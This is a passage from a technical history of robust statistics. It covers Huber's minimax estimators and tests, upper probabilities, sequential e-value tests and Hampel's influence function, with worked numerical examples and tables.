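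Many users set k to 1.345, which gives 95 percent efficiency when all the readings are normal. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) uses this value in a simulation. The minimax value for 5 percent contamination is 1.40, while 1.345 is minimax for about 5.8 percent. The two values are easy to confuse, but this does little practical harm, since at ε = 0.05 the largest variance is 1.257 with k = 1.345 and 1.256 with k = 1.40.

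A more serious concern is that nobody knows ε. *Connections between Semiparametrics and Robustness* (2013) measures the effect of a wrong guess by dividing the estimator's largest variance at the true ε by the smallest value that any k could guarantee there. If a laboratory assumes 5 percent contamination, this ratio is 1.02 when the true figure is 1 percent, 1.01 when it is 10 percent and 1.07 when it is 20 percent. A rough idea of ε is therefore enough to choose k. But the largest variance changes much more, rising from 1.26 to 1.51 if the contamination is 10 percent instead of the assumed 5.

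### Five readings by hand

The technician's readings of the gauge were 207, 212, 215, 221 and 320 nm above a reference point, and the last should have been 220. Suppose the standard deviation of a good reading is known to be 13 nm, as in the measurement guide's example. With k = 1.40, a reading's influence on the estimate stops growing once the reading is 1.40 × 13 = 18.2 nm away.

The median, 215, is a convenient starting point. The distances from it are −8, −3, 0, 6 and 105, and the rule cuts the last to 18.2. These pulls add up to 13.2, so the estimate has to move up. Each 1 nm increase reduces each of the four uncut pulls by 1 and leaves the cut one unchanged, so the total falls by 4. The estimate should therefore rise by 13.2/4 = 3.3 nm, to 218.3 nm.

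At 218.3, the distances are −11.3, −6.3, −3.3, 2.7 and 101.7. Only the last is still beyond 18.2, and the pulls add up to zero, so 218.3 is the solution. It is also the ordinary mean of the data after the wild reading is moved to 218.3 + 18.2 = 236.5, which explains why Huber considered his estimator closely related to Winsorizing.

With the correct value of 220, Huber's estimate would be 215, so the mistake shifts it by 3.3 nm, compared with 20 nm for the mean. If the technician had written 1,000 instead of 320, Huber's estimate would still be 218.3. In this sample the median and the trimmed mean happen to be closer to the correct value.

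The standard deviation is usually unknown, and calculating it from these readings would be useless because the wild reading inflates it to 48 nm. Hu and Wiens (2026), in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, suggest dividing the median absolute distance from the estimated length by 0.6745, which gives the right answer for large normal samples. The absolute distances from 215 have a median of 6, so the first estimate of the standard deviation is 8.9 nm. The cut-off is then 12.5 nm and the estimate of the length is 216.9. Repeating the two steps until neither value changes gives 216.2.

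Huber's original theorem assumes that the standard deviation is known, so it does not cover this procedure. According to *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel’s Problem)*, Li and Zamar solved the minimax problem in 1991 for an unknown standard deviation.

### Other sets of distributions

Huber proved a more general theorem that includes the contaminated normal distribution as one case. Suppose F can be any member of a convex set of distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. If F₀ has the smallest Fisher information in the set, then, under regularity conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate for F₀ minimizes the largest asymptotic variance over the set.

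The proof mixes F₀ with any other member F₁, in the proportions 1 − t and t, and follows 1/V(ψ₀, F) as t increases from 0 to 1. This quantity is the square of a linear function of t divided by another linear function, so it is convex. At t = 0, its slope is

∫ (2ψ₀′ − ψ₀²)(f₁ − f₀) dx,

which is also the slope of the Fisher information. That slope cannot be negative, since F₀ has the least information. A convex function that starts with a non-negative slope never falls below its starting value, so V(ψ₀, F₁) is at most V(ψ₀, F₀).

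The choice of set can therefore justify very different estimators. The mean is again minimax among distributions with variance at most M, because the normal distribution with variance M has the least information. Among symmetric distributions whose density at the centre is at least c, the double-exponential distribution with central density c has the least information, so the minimax estimator is the median. Huber's ψ₀ likewise depends on the assumption that a fixed fraction of the readings is bad and the rest are exactly normal.

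Huber also considered the set of all symmetric distributions whose distribution function differs from the normal one by at most ε at any point. This set does not require any of the readings to be exactly normal, and it lets Nature remove probability from the centre as well as add it in the tails. Loh shows that the least informative density is proportional to a squared cosine near zero, normal at intermediate distances and exponential in the tails. The corresponding ψ resembles ψ₀, but the smallest errors have slightly less influence than in proportion to their size. Huber's solution applies for ε up to about 0.03, and *A Note on Huber's Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1972) extends it to larger values.

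Loh states the theorem more generally, for any symmetric, sufficiently smooth central density g whose logarithm is concave, not only the normal. The least informative density equals (1 − ε)g where the slope of log g is at most k in absolute value, and has exponential tails beyond that region.

If log g is not concave, the worst contamination can lie elsewhere. Collins and Wiens (1985), in *Minimax Variance M-Estimators in ε-Contamination Models*, found cases where it is confined to two bands, from a to b on each side of the centre, and others where it occupies infinitely many separate intervals. Bands make sense for heavy-tailed central densities. The best estimator for such a density already gives little weight to very distant readings, so bad readings at intermediate distances increase its variance more.

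The approach does not always work for estimating a standard deviation. Under symmetric contamination, Huber's location estimate still approaches the correct centre, but contamination changes the value that an estimate of scale approaches. Huber checked numerically that a saddle point exists for the contaminated normal distribution when ε is below 0.04. Wiens and Wu (1990), in *Asymptotic Minimax Properties of M-Estimators of Scale*, proved that none exists for ε between about 0.10 and 0.205. At the upper end of this range, the estimator has a standardized variance of 1.47 under the least informative distribution, but 2.78 if all the contamination is at zero. A minimax estimator of scale may still exist in these cases, but finding the least informative distribution no longer identifies it.

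### Other kinds of estimator

Tukey had recommended trimmed means, which are not M-estimators. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, showed that Huber's minimax result also applies to L-estimators and R-estimators, the two other common types of location estimator. L-estimators are weighted averages of the sorted readings, and include trimmed means. R-estimators, such as the median of all pairwise averages, derive from rank tests.

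For ε = 0.05, the minimax trimmed mean drops about 10.2 percent of the readings at each end, the proportion that lies beyond k on each side under f₀. Its largest variance is 1.256, the same as that of Huber's estimator. When all the readings are normal, its variance is 6.2 percent above that of the sample mean, compared with 4.7 percent for Huber's estimator. Tukey's 6 percent trimming has a largest variance of 1.278, less than 2 percent above the optimum.

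This agreement between types of estimator depends on the set of distributions. Collins and Wiens (1989), in *Minimax Properties of M-, R- and L-Estimators of Location in Levy Neighbourhoods*, allowed small shifts in the readings, such as those from rounding, as well as a small fraction of gross errors. With this set, the minimax property still holds for R-estimators but fails for L-estimators. They proved the failure by constructing a group of distributions under which the L-estimator designed for the least informative case has its smallest variance in that case, rather than its largest.

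### Regression and the choice of where to measure

Huber's estimator extends to regression, in which a response depends on several measured quantities, each with an unknown coefficient. The estimate minimizes the sum of ρ over the differences between the observed and fitted responses. When the number of coefficients is fixed and the number of observations grows, the minimax variance is the same as for location.

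The result changes when the number of coefficients grows along with the data. Donoho and Montanari studied regressions with m observations per coefficient and normally distributed predictors. When the statistician chooses the best k for Huber's ψ, the smallest guaranteed variance per coefficient is

1 / (I(F₀) − 1/m),

provided that I(F₀) is greater than 1/m. Otherwise no choice of k gives a finite guarantee. With 5 percent contamination, I(F₀) is 0.796. The guarantee is then 1.44 with ten observations per coefficient, 1.68 with five and 3.38 with two, and it disappears below about 1.26. Donoho and Montanari point out that this supports an old rule among crystallographers to have at least five observations for each coefficient.

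Their simulation had 500 observations and 250 coefficients, with bad errors placed at equal distances on either side of zero. With 5 percent bad errors, the standard error stayed near 1.9 as the distance increased from 5 to 100. With 18.75 percent, it rose from 3.5 to 37.9 over the same range. That percentage is close to the level where the guarantee fails for two observations per coefficient. For a single location, by contrast, Huber's estimator has a finite guarantee for every ε below 1.

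Robustness also matters when choosing where to take measurements. An engineer who fits a straight line to an instrument's response can estimate it most precisely by taking half the readings at each end of the range. But if the true response is slightly curved, readings at the ends alone will not reveal the curve, and the line may be badly wrong in the middle. Hu and Wiens look for designs that minimize the largest mean squared error of the fitted response, summed over the range, when the curvature or other departure from the line has size at most κ/√n for a constant κ.

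For large samples, the largest error is 1/n times the sum of a scatter term proportional to Huber's V(ψ, F) and a bias term proportional to κ². The best design therefore depends on the estimator only through the weight on bias, which is κ²/(V + κ²) when the errors are independent. If κ² and the error variance are both 1, this weight is 0.50 for least squares. For Huber's estimator with k = 1.345 and normal errors, V is 1.053 and the weight is 0.49. Hu and Wiens advise experimenters to ignore such small differences and set the weight according to how much they want to reduce bias relative to scatter. They can then use the same design for both estimators.

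## Robust tests, exact finite-sample results and upper probabilities, 1965 to 1973

Huber saw two faults in his 1964 theory. It allows only symmetric contamination, an assumption he later called "repugnant" because it goes against the spirit of robustness. It also treats 1 percent contamination the same way at every sample size, although about 90 percent of samples of ten readings would contain no bad ones, while a sample of a thousand would contain about ten on average. Looking back in 2009, Huber thought the second fault was much more serious, although critics had mostly complained about the first. He dealt with both by turning from estimation to testing and then back to estimation.

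### What one-sided errors do

Bad readings that all fall on one side of the true value shift the estimate at any sample size. Suppose a fraction ε of the readings lie far above the true value and the rest are normal with standard deviation 1. In large samples the median then approaches the point b at which (1 − ε)Φ(b) = ½, so its bias is

b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

the formula that Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives for the median's largest bias. For ε = 0.05 this is 0.066. The estimator that Huber derived in 1964 for the same ε, with k = 1.40, can be off by 0.088, and the mean by any amount.

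No estimator has a smaller largest bias than the median, as Huber had already shown in 1964. To see why, consider the density

f(x) = (1 − ε) max{φ(x − b), φ(x + b)},

whose total probability is 2(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1. It is nowhere below (1 − ε)φ(x − b), so it is a contaminated version of the normal distribution centred at b. For the same reason it is a contaminated version of the one centred at −b. Readings from f cannot reveal which centre is the true one, and whatever value an estimate settles on is at least b away from one of them.

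How much this bias matters depends on the sample size. Under symmetric contamination, the guaranteed standard error of the 1964 estimator is √(1.256/n). With 20 readings it is 0.25, so the estimator's bias of 0.088 adds little. The standard error falls to 0.088 at about 160 readings and to 0.066, the median's bias, at about 290. Beyond roughly 140 readings, the median has the smaller worst-case mean squared error. In the limit only the bias counts, so a criterion that allowed asymmetry would always select the median. Huber imposed symmetry to avoid this, because he judged that scatter usually matters more than bias at practical sample sizes and contamination rates. He thought it enough to check afterwards that the estimator still does well when the contamination is asymmetric.

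That check can turn out badly for confidence intervals. Fraiman and colleagues simulated normal samples with some readings all at 4 standard deviations. They calculated the usual 95 percent interval, which ignores bias, from Huber's estimator with k = 1.345. The table shows how often the interval contained the true centre.

| Readings at 4 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
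| 5 percent | 92% | 92% | 88% | 82% |
| 10 percent | 91% | 84% | 67% | 39% |
| 20 percent | 82% | 45% | 8% | 0% |

The intervals get worse with more data, because they shrink around the wrong value.

Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar therefore looked for the ψ that performs best when bias and variance count together and the contamination can be of any shape. For an estimator with bias b and standard error s, the half-width q of a 95 percent interval has to satisfy

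Φ((q − b)/s) + Φ((q + b)/s) − 1 = 0.95.

They minimized the largest q over the contamination neighbourhood. The exact solution involves a hyperbolic tangent, but it is practically indistinguishable from Huber's ψ with a suitable cut-off, and their largest half-widths agree to four decimal places. The best cut-offs for 5 percent contamination are as follows:

| n | Cut-off k | Half-width q |
|---|---|---|
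| 20 | 1.158 | 0.519 |
| 40 | 1.031 | 0.382 |
| 100 | 0.838 | 0.265 |
| 500 | 0.552 | 0.157 |

As n grows, the cut-off falls towards zero and the estimate moves towards the median, while the half-width cannot fall below 0.066. So the symmetry objection does not rule out Huber's type of estimator, but a fixed cut-off of 1.345 or 1.40 does not suit large samples.

These results still use large-sample approximations to b and s. Ruckdeschel and Kohl (2018), in *Computation of Finite Sample Risks of M-Estimators on Neighborhoods*, tested the approach against numerically exact mean squared errors, leaving out samples in which half or more of the readings are bad. With five readings and 4.5 percent contamination, the best cut-off is 1.17. The mean-squared-error version of the Fraiman criterion gives 1.37, which raises the worst error by 0.7 percent. The simplest large-sample formula gives 1.95,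 which raises that error by 8.7 percent.

### A test that no single reading can decide

Huber's own way of avoiding the problem began with testing. The best test between two fully specified distributions P₀ and P₁, with densities p₀ and p₁, multiplies the likelihood ratios p₁(xᵢ)/p₀(xᵢ) of all the readings and compares the product with a threshold. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that a single ratio near zero or infinity can upset the whole product. If P₀ and P₁ are normal with variance 1 and means −0.5 and 0.5, the ratio is eˣ, so one reading of 10 outweighs nineteen readings of −0.5.

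The obvious remedy is to cut off each likelihood ratio below at some c′ and above at some c″. Huber proved that this is the minimax solution when each hypothesis is widened to a contamination neighbourhood, (1 − ε)P₀ + εH₀ against (1 − ε)P₁ + εH₁, where H₀ and H₁ can be any distributions.

As with the 1964 estimator, the solution comes from looking for Nature's best choice. When the first hypothesis is true, Nature wants the readings to look as if they came from P₁. It can only add probability to (1 − ε)p₀, and it does so where p₁/p₀ is large, adding just enough to bring the ratio down to a constant. When the second hypothesis is true, it does the reverse. This gives the pair of densities

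q₀ = (1 − ε)p₀ where p₁/p₀ < c″, and (1 − ε)p₁/c″ elsewhere,

q₁ = (1 − ε)p₁ where p₁/p₀ > c′, and c′(1 − ε)p₀ elsewhere.

The requirement that each density has total probability 1 fixes c″ and c′. Dividing one by the other gives

q₁/q₀ = max(c′, min(c″, p₁/p₀)),

which is the original ratio with both cut-offs.

No other pair is worse for the statistician. Under any distribution in the first neighbourhood, the event A that this ratio exceeds some t between c′ and c″ has probability at most (1 − ε)P₀(A) + ε. The density q₀ reaches that limit because all its added probability lies inside A. This holds for every t, so large ratios are at least as probable under q₀ as under any other distribution in the neighbourhood. The same is true of the product of n independent ratios. For any sample size and any threshold, the probability of wrongly rejecting the first hypothesis is therefore largest under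 q₀, and by the same argument the probability of wrongly accepting it is largest under q₁. Statisticians call (q₀, q₁) a least favourable pair. The best test between q₀ and q₁ is minimax for the two neighbourhoods, because a test with better guarantees would also have to beat it on the pair itself.

Nothing in this argument requires large samples or symmetric contamination.

For N(−a, 1) against N(a, 1) the ratio is e^(2ax), so cutting it off amounts to replacing each reading x by ψ(x) = max(−k, min(k, x)), the function from 1964. The test adds up these values and, if both errors are equally serious, decides by the sign of the sum. The condition on the total probability becomes

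Φ(k + a) + e^(−2ak) Φ(a − k) = 1/(1 − ε).

With a = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, k ≈ 0.95, so each reading can multiply or divide the evidence by at most 2.59.

With 20 readings, the test without cut-offs has an error probability of 1.3 percent if every reading is good. But there is a 64 percent chance that at least one reading is bad, and a single bad reading can be extreme enough to reverse the decision, so the test's worst-case error probability is about 65 percent. Huber's test has an error probability of about 1.7 percent with good data and at most about 5.3 percent with contaminated data.

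The equation has a solution only if 2Φ(a) is greater than 1/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.05, a must exceed 0.066, which is also the largest bias of the median. The two values coincide because at a = 0.066 the two neighbourhoods begin to share a distribution, the density f from the argument about bias, so no test can guarantee better results than a coin toss. When a is just above 0.066, k is close to zero and the test does little more than count positive and negative readings.

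Huber also solved the problem for neighbourhoods in total variation, which contain every distribution that differs from the assumed one by at most ε in the probability of any event. These sets are larger because Nature may remove probability as well as add it. The solution has the same form but a lower cut-off. For a = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, k drops from 0.95 to 0.82.

### From the test to an estimate

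In a 1968 paper on robust confidence limits, Huber turned the test into an estimator. The user first chooses a distance a. The criterion is then the smallest α for which

P(T < θ − a) ≤ α and P(T > θ + a) ≤ α

for every θ and every distribution in the contamination neighbourhood. In other words, the interval from T − a to T + a may lie entirely above the true value with probability at most α, and entirely below it with probability at most α.

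Any estimator T that shifts with the data gives a test between the centres −a and a, which chooses a if T is positive and −a if T is negative. The test errs when T overshoots a true centre of −a, or undershoots a true centre of a, by more than a. So α cannot be smaller than the error probability of the minimax test of 1965.

An estimator that reaches this limit is easy to construct. For each possible value t, apply the minimax test to the centres t − a and t + a. For small t the sum Σ ψ(xᵢ − t) is positive and the test favours the upper centre, and for large t it favours the lower one. The estimate is the value at which the verdict changes, where

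Σ ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0.

This is an M-estimator of the 1964 type, but its guarantee is exact for every n and holds even if the bad readings all fall on one side. The cut-off k comes from the same equation as in the test and depends on ε and a but not on n.

Sometimes a whole range of values solves the equation. With readings of 0 and 5 and k = 1, every T between 1 and 4 is a solution, since the pulls are then +1 and −1. Huber's estimate is 1 or 4, chosen by tossing a coin, rather than the more natural midpoint, 2.5. If one reading is wild, the midpoint can be arbitrarily far off, whereas the coin toss picks the value near the good reading half the time. The difficulty disappears for odd n and soon becomes negligible for even n. For two readings with a = 1 and ε = 0.043, where k is 1 to the accuracy given, Huber calculated a guaranteed α of 0.140, which Ruckdeschel and Kohl later confirmed. With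 perfectly normal data, the mean of two readings would have an α of 0.079.

For 5 percent contamination, the cut-off changes with a as follows.

| Distance a, in standard deviations | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off k | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

All these values are below the 1.40 of the asymptotic theory. Suppose the technician wants the estimate from the five gauge readings to be within 13 nm of the true length, where 13 nm is also the standard deviation of a good reading. The cut-off is then 12.3 nm instead of 18.2 nm, and the estimate is 216.8 nm instead of 218.3 nm. With 20 readings and a = 6.5 nm, the calculation for the test applies directly, so the estimate is more than 6.5 nm too high with probability at most 5.3 percent, and the same bound holds for being more than 6.5 nm too low.

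A user who wants a fixed α will choose a smaller a as the sample grows, so the cut-off depends indirectly on n and eventually falls to zero. In the calculation by Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar for 500 readings, the half-width was 0.157 and the best cut-off was 0.552. Putting a = 0.157 into Huber's exact equation gives 0.55. At 20 readings the agreement is poorer, with 1.16 against 0.96. Some difference is to be expected, because one theory is exact and the other approximate, and they define the error of an interval slightly differently.

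The exact results can also be connected with large-sample theory by letting both ε and a shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Huber defended this by arguing that ordinary tests of fit can only just detect departures of that size. Larger ones should show up when the statistician examines the data, and robustness insures against the rest. Ruckdeschel and Kohl compared the exact and large-sample cut-offs for such a sequence. With five readings, 4.5 percent contamination and a = 1.15, the exact value of k is 0.95 and the large-sample value is 1.68, but using the large-sample value raises the worst α only from 2.6 to 3.1 percent. With 100 readings, 1 percent contamination and a = 0.26, the cut-offs are 1.50 and 1.68, and the values of α differ by about 0.01 of a percentage point. The second fault in the 1964 theory, though serious in principle, therefore had modest consequences.

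Huber told Buja and Künsch that he had never been sure whether the 1964 theory was "the real thing", and that he felt more strongly that the 1968 paper was. He thought the 1968 paper was important because it showed that essentially the same procedures are optimal asymptotically under symmetric contamination and exactly under any contamination. He believed this settled the symmetry question and regretted that few people knew it. He thought the result was neglected because people were not used to fixing the length of an interval and minimizing α.

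Huber's result also has practical limits. Statisticians usually fix the confidence level and let the data determine the interval's length, and Fraiman and colleagues remark that adapting the result to this practice is far from straightforward. The theorem also assumes that the scale is known and relies on the estimate shifting with the data. Huber thought the approach could not handle parametric families more general than location and scale. The theorem convincingly answers the symmetry objection to the 1964 problem, but it does not supply a general theory of robust estimation.

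### Upper probabilities

Volker Strassen read Huber's paper on tests and recognized the argument. His thesis had described inaccurate knowledge of probabilities using capacities, set functions that Gustave Choquet had introduced in potential theory. By 1965 Strassen had a general theorem about tests for finite sets of outcomes. Huber recalled that they tried for some time to extend it without success and decided on a last attempt during a long walk in the woods above Zurich in 1970. Huber did most of the remaining work at Princeton, while Strassen moved on to computational complexity.

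Their result uses upper probabilities. The upper probability v(A) of an event A is the largest probability that any distribution in a set gives to it. For the contamination neighbourhood of P,

v(A) = (1 − ε)P(A) + ε

for every non-empty A, and v(∅) = 0. A reading more than three standard deviations above the centre has probability 0.0013 under the normal distribution and upper probability 0.051 when ε = 0.05.

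These numbers determine the neighbourhood. If Q(A) ≤ v(A) for every event A, applying the inequality to the complement of A gives Q(A) ≥ (1 − ε)P(A). The difference Q − (1 − ε)P is therefore never negative, and dividing it by ε gives a probability distribution H.

Upper probabilities do not add up like ordinary ones. An event and its complement have upper probabilities that sum to 1 + ε here. But they satisfy a weaker condition,

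v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B),

and a set function with this property is 2-alternating. For the contamination neighbourhood the two sides are equal if A and B overlap. If both are non-empty and do not overlap, the left side contains ε once and the right side twice. Buja (1986), in *On the Huber-Strassen Theorem*, gives a short proof that covers total variation as well. In both cases v(A) is a concave function of P(A), and concavity implies the inequality.

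Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, proved that a least favourable pair of distributions exists if 2-alternating upper probabilities describe both hypotheses and some continuity conditions hold. Testing between two large sets of distributions then reduces to an ordinary likelihood ratio test between the two distributions in the pair, and the same pair works for every threshold and every number of independent observations.

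The 2-alternating condition matters because likelihood ratio tests use nested events. The event "the ratio exceeds t" contains the corresponding event for every larger t. A least favourable distribution must give every event in such a chain its upper probability simultaneously. Under contamination this is easy, because putting all the bad readings into the smallest event also puts them into the larger ones. The 2-alternating condition guarantees that the same is possible for any chain.

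The inequality can fail in simple cases. Suppose a factory has two machines. The first makes items of grades 1 and 2 in equal numbers, the second makes items of grades 3 and 4 in equal numbers, and nobody knows what share λ of the output comes from the first machine. The event "grade 1 or 3" has probability ½ whatever λ is, and so does "grade 1 or 4". Their union, "grade 1, 3 or 4", has upper probability 1, reached at λ = 0. Their intersection, "grade 1", has upper probability ½, reached at λ = 1. The left side of the inequality is therefore 1.5 and the right side is 1.

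Suppose a buyer uses one item to test whether a batch came from this factory or from a rival whose items have grades 1 to 4 in proportions of 40, 10, 30 and 20 percent. The least favourable share, the one hardest to test against, depends on what probability of wrongly ruling out the factory the buyer accepts. It is λ = 4/7 if that probability is below ½ and λ = 1/3 if it is higher.

Huber and Strassen's original conditions required, in effect, that if closed sets shrink to the empty set, their upper probabilities shrink to zero. Contamination on the real line violates this condition. The sets "readings above 10", "above 100", "above 1,000" and so on eventually exclude every reading, but each has an upper probability of at least ε, because the bad readings can all lie beyond any given limit. The general theorem therefore did not cover the contaminated normal distribution, the case from which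 it had started, although Huber's explicit solution of 1965 did. Buja closed this gap by showing that one can redefine which outcomes count as close together, without changing which events have probabilities, so that the space becomes compact and the theorem applies.

Economists later used set functions of the same kind in Choquet expected utility.

### In what sense the condition is necessary

Huber and Strassen called their condition "in a certain sense also necessary". For a finite set of outcomes, this means that if a set of distributions is determined by its upper probabilities and has a least favourable pair against every single distribution outside it, its upper probability must be 2-alternating. Lembcke (1988), in *The necessity of strongly subadditive capacities for Neyman-Pearson minimax tests*, extended this result to much more general spaces. Bednarski (1982), in *Binary Experiments*,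 found a related characterization based on the existence of a least informative pair of distributions rather than on minimax tests.

For some years researchers took these theorems to mean that robust testing needed 2-alternating upper probabilities. Augustin (1999), in *Globally Least Favorable Pairs and Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability*, objected that the theorems' premise is artificial, because someone testing against a particular alternative does not need a least favourable pair for every other alternative. In the factory example, if the rival's proportions are 40, 10, 40 and 10 percent, λ = ½ is least favourable for every test, although the factory's upper probability is still not 2-alternating.

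Augustin worked with general interval probability, which requires only that some set of distributions attain the lower and upper probabilities of each event. In *Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability by Globally Least Favorable Pairs* (Augustin, 1999), he showed that least favourable pairs exist in many useful cases of this kind, including one where a parameter is known only to lie in an interval. For example, if the mean of a normal distribution lies between −1 and −0.5 under one hypothesis and between 0.5 and 1 under the other, the least favourable pair consists of the normal distributions with means −0.5 and 0.5.

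He then allowed for contamination around such sets. Under fairly mild conditions, one can first find the least favourable pair without contamination, then contaminate its two members and apply the existing theory. With 5 percent contamination, the example with two intervals becomes Huber's test with a = 0.5 and a cut-off of 0.95. This extension is useful in practice because few hypotheses specify a distribution exactly, even without contamination.

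Where no pair works for every test, Augustin used a pair that is least favourable at a single chosen significance level. The factory example has such pairs, with λ = 4/7 for levels below ½. Such pairs exist under quite general conditions and still yield a minimax test, but the statistician can no longer rely on the same pair for all levels and sample sizes. Wallner continued this line of work in *Bi-elastic Neighbourhood Models* (2003) by constructing neighbourhoods that need not be 2-alternating.

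### Stopping whenever the evidence is strong enough

Huber's 1965 paper also covered sequential tests, in which the statistician multiplies the cut-off ratios one by one and stops when the product leaves a fixed range. Huber did not explain how to choose the limits of this range so that the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis stays below a given level, such as 5 percent. Pham later showed in *Robust Sequential Testing* (1985) that the test based on Huber's pair is also asymptotically minimax for the expected number of readings, when the two hypotheses approach each other and the neighbourhoods shrink at a suitable rate.

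Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, filled this gap with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It can be seen as the return on a bet of 1 unit against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true and each new reading gives an e-value conditional on the earlier readings, a gambler who starts with 1 unit and reinvests everything has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The statistician can therefore check the results after each reading and reject the hypothesis as soon as the product of the e-values reaches 20, with a probability of at most 5 percent of rejecting a true hypothesis.

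For contamination neighbourhoods, Huber's ratio q₁/q₀ already has this property. Its expected value under q₀ is the total probability of q₁, which is 1. Large ratios are at least as probable under q₀ as under any other distribution in the neighbourhood, so the expected value is never more than 1. In the example with a = 0.5, each reading can raise the logarithm of the product by at most 0.95, so reaching 20 takes at least four readings, however extreme they are. If the second hypothesis is true and all the readings are good, the logarithm rises by 0.32 per reading on average, and rejection takes roughly 9 readings. With the worst 5 percent contamination, the average rise is 0.26 and rejection takes about 12. The ordinary likelihood ratio would need about 6 with good data, but one bad reading could push its product past 20 when the first hypothesis is true.

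Saha and Ramdas work with the larger total variation neighbourhoods and allow the contamination of each reading to depend on earlier readings. This matters, for example, if an instrument drifts after a fault or if an opponent who sees the data chooses the bad values. They also replace the single distributions P₀ and P₁ with arbitrary sets. Their guarantee against false rejection needs no conditions on these sets, but their results on how fast the evidence accumulates need some. As ε approaches zero, the rate approaches the best possible rate without contamination, which is 0.5 per reading in the example.

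The tradeoff is that their test stops only to reject the hypothesis, whereas Huber's can also stop to accept it. A factory that has to release or scrap a batch would still need a rule for stopping when the evidence remains weak.

Huber found his pair of distributions by an informed guess and then proved that it was the right one. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, derives such pairs systematically from large-sample theory. For two distributions with densities g₀ and g₁, the error probability of the best test with n readings shrinks roughly like ρⁿ, where ρ is the smallest value of

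∫ g₁ᵘ g₀¹⁻ᵘ dx

for u between 0 and 1. The asymptotically least favourable pair is the one with the largest ρ. In the example, ρ is 0.88 for the two normal distributions and 0.94 for Huber's pair, so contamination roughly doubles the number of readings needed for a given small error probability.

Gül proved that if a test is minimax at every finite sample size, its least favourable pair also solves this asymptotic problem. So if the asymptotic problem has a unique solution, only that solution can be the least favourable pair for such a test. He also proved that a pair that is least favourable for one reading at every threshold is least favourable for any number of readings. He used these results to extend Huber's solution for total variation to neighbourhoods of different sizes around the two hypotheses, which is useful if a laboratory knows its instrument's behaviour better under one hypothesis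 than the other.

The asymptotic problem can have a solution when the exact problem has none. This happens when the neighbourhoods contain all distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure based on the average log-likelihood ratio) of the assumed one. For a single reading, a minimax test then exists only if it may randomize, and this solution does not extend to several readings. The exact results of 1965 and 1968 therefore depend on how Huber described small departures from a model, and for other reasonable descriptions only the large-sample guarantee is available.

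## Rival accounts of robustness since 1968

Huber's minimax theory covered location and, less completely, scale. Frank Hampel, who finished a thesis on robust estimation at Berkeley in 1968, found an approach that also works for other parameters. He asked how much an estimate moves when a small part of the distribution changes, instead of beginning with a set of distributions. Hampel arrived in Zurich the same year. Huber told Buja and Künsch that Strassen had refused the consulting duties of his new post there and had negotiated to bring Hampel to do them.

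### The influence of one reading

Let T(F) be the value that an estimate approaches in large samples when the readings follow F. Hampel mixed F with a small fraction t of readings that all lie at one point x. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate then moves,

IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t,

where Δₓ is the distribution that always yields x. It is essentially the first derivative of the estimator, as Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes it.

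For an M-estimator of location with F centred at zero, T solves (1 − t)E_F[ψ(X − T)] + tψ(x − T) = 0. When t is small, T is small as well, and the first term is close to −T E_F(ψ′). Therefore

IF(x) = ψ(x) / E_F(ψ′).

The influence function (IF) of an M-estimator is its defining function ψ multiplied by a constant. The average of IF² is the asymptotic variance, E(ψ²)/[E(ψ′)]². Hampel called the largest absolute value of the IF the gross-error sensitivity, γ*.

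His other main measure was the breakdown point. Its finite-sample version is the largest fraction of the readings that an opponent could replace without being able to move the estimate arbitrarily far. The table gives all three measures for standard normal errors, with large-sample breakdown points.

| Estimator | Influence of a reading at x | γ* | Breakdown point | Asymptotic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
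| Mean | x | unlimited | 0 | 1 |
| Median | ±1.25 | 1.25 | ½ | 1.57 |
| Huber, k = 1.40 | 1.19x up to a distance of 1.40, then ±1.67 | 1.67 | ½ | 1.05 |

Multiplying γ* by the fraction of bad readings approximates the largest bias. At 5 percent contamination, this gives 0.063 for the median and 0.083 for Huber's estimator, and the exact values are 0.066 and 0.088. The approximation gets worse as contamination grows. At 25 percent it gives 0.31 for the median, where the exact value is 0.43. Loh reproduces a rule of thumb from a 1986 book by Hampel and three colleagues that the approximation is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half.

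A single reading can move the mean anywhere, so its breakdown point is 0. Huber's estimator, with a known scale, breaks down only when the median does. If m of n readings are bad, their total pull is at most mk, which the good readings can balance as long as they are in the majority. Suppose two of the technician's five gauge readings are far too high and the other three are 207, 212 and 215. The median is 215 and Huber's estimate is 223.5, however high the two bad readings are. A third bad reading could move both estimates anywhere.

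A trimmed mean has a breakdown point equal to the fraction it drops at each end. The minimax trimmed mean for 5 percent contamination has the same worst-case variance as Huber's estimator, so the minimax criterion of 1964 rates them equally. But the trimmed mean breaks down sooner, at about 10 percent contamination, and Hampel considered 5 to 10 percent of wrong values normal for real data.

### The smallest variance for a given sensitivity

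Hampel looked for the estimator with the smallest asymptotic variance at the assumed model among those whose γ* is at most some bound c. For any smooth family of densities f_θ, the score s(x) is the derivative of log f_θ(x) with respect to θ, and the influence function is ψ/E(ψs). Rescaling ψ so that E(ψs) = 1 makes ψ the influence function and E(ψ²) the variance. Hampel also required E(ψ) = 0, so that the estimate approaches the true θ when the model is exactly right.

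For any constants a and d,

E[(ψ − (s − a)/d)²] = E(ψ²) − 2/d + E[(s − a)²]/d².

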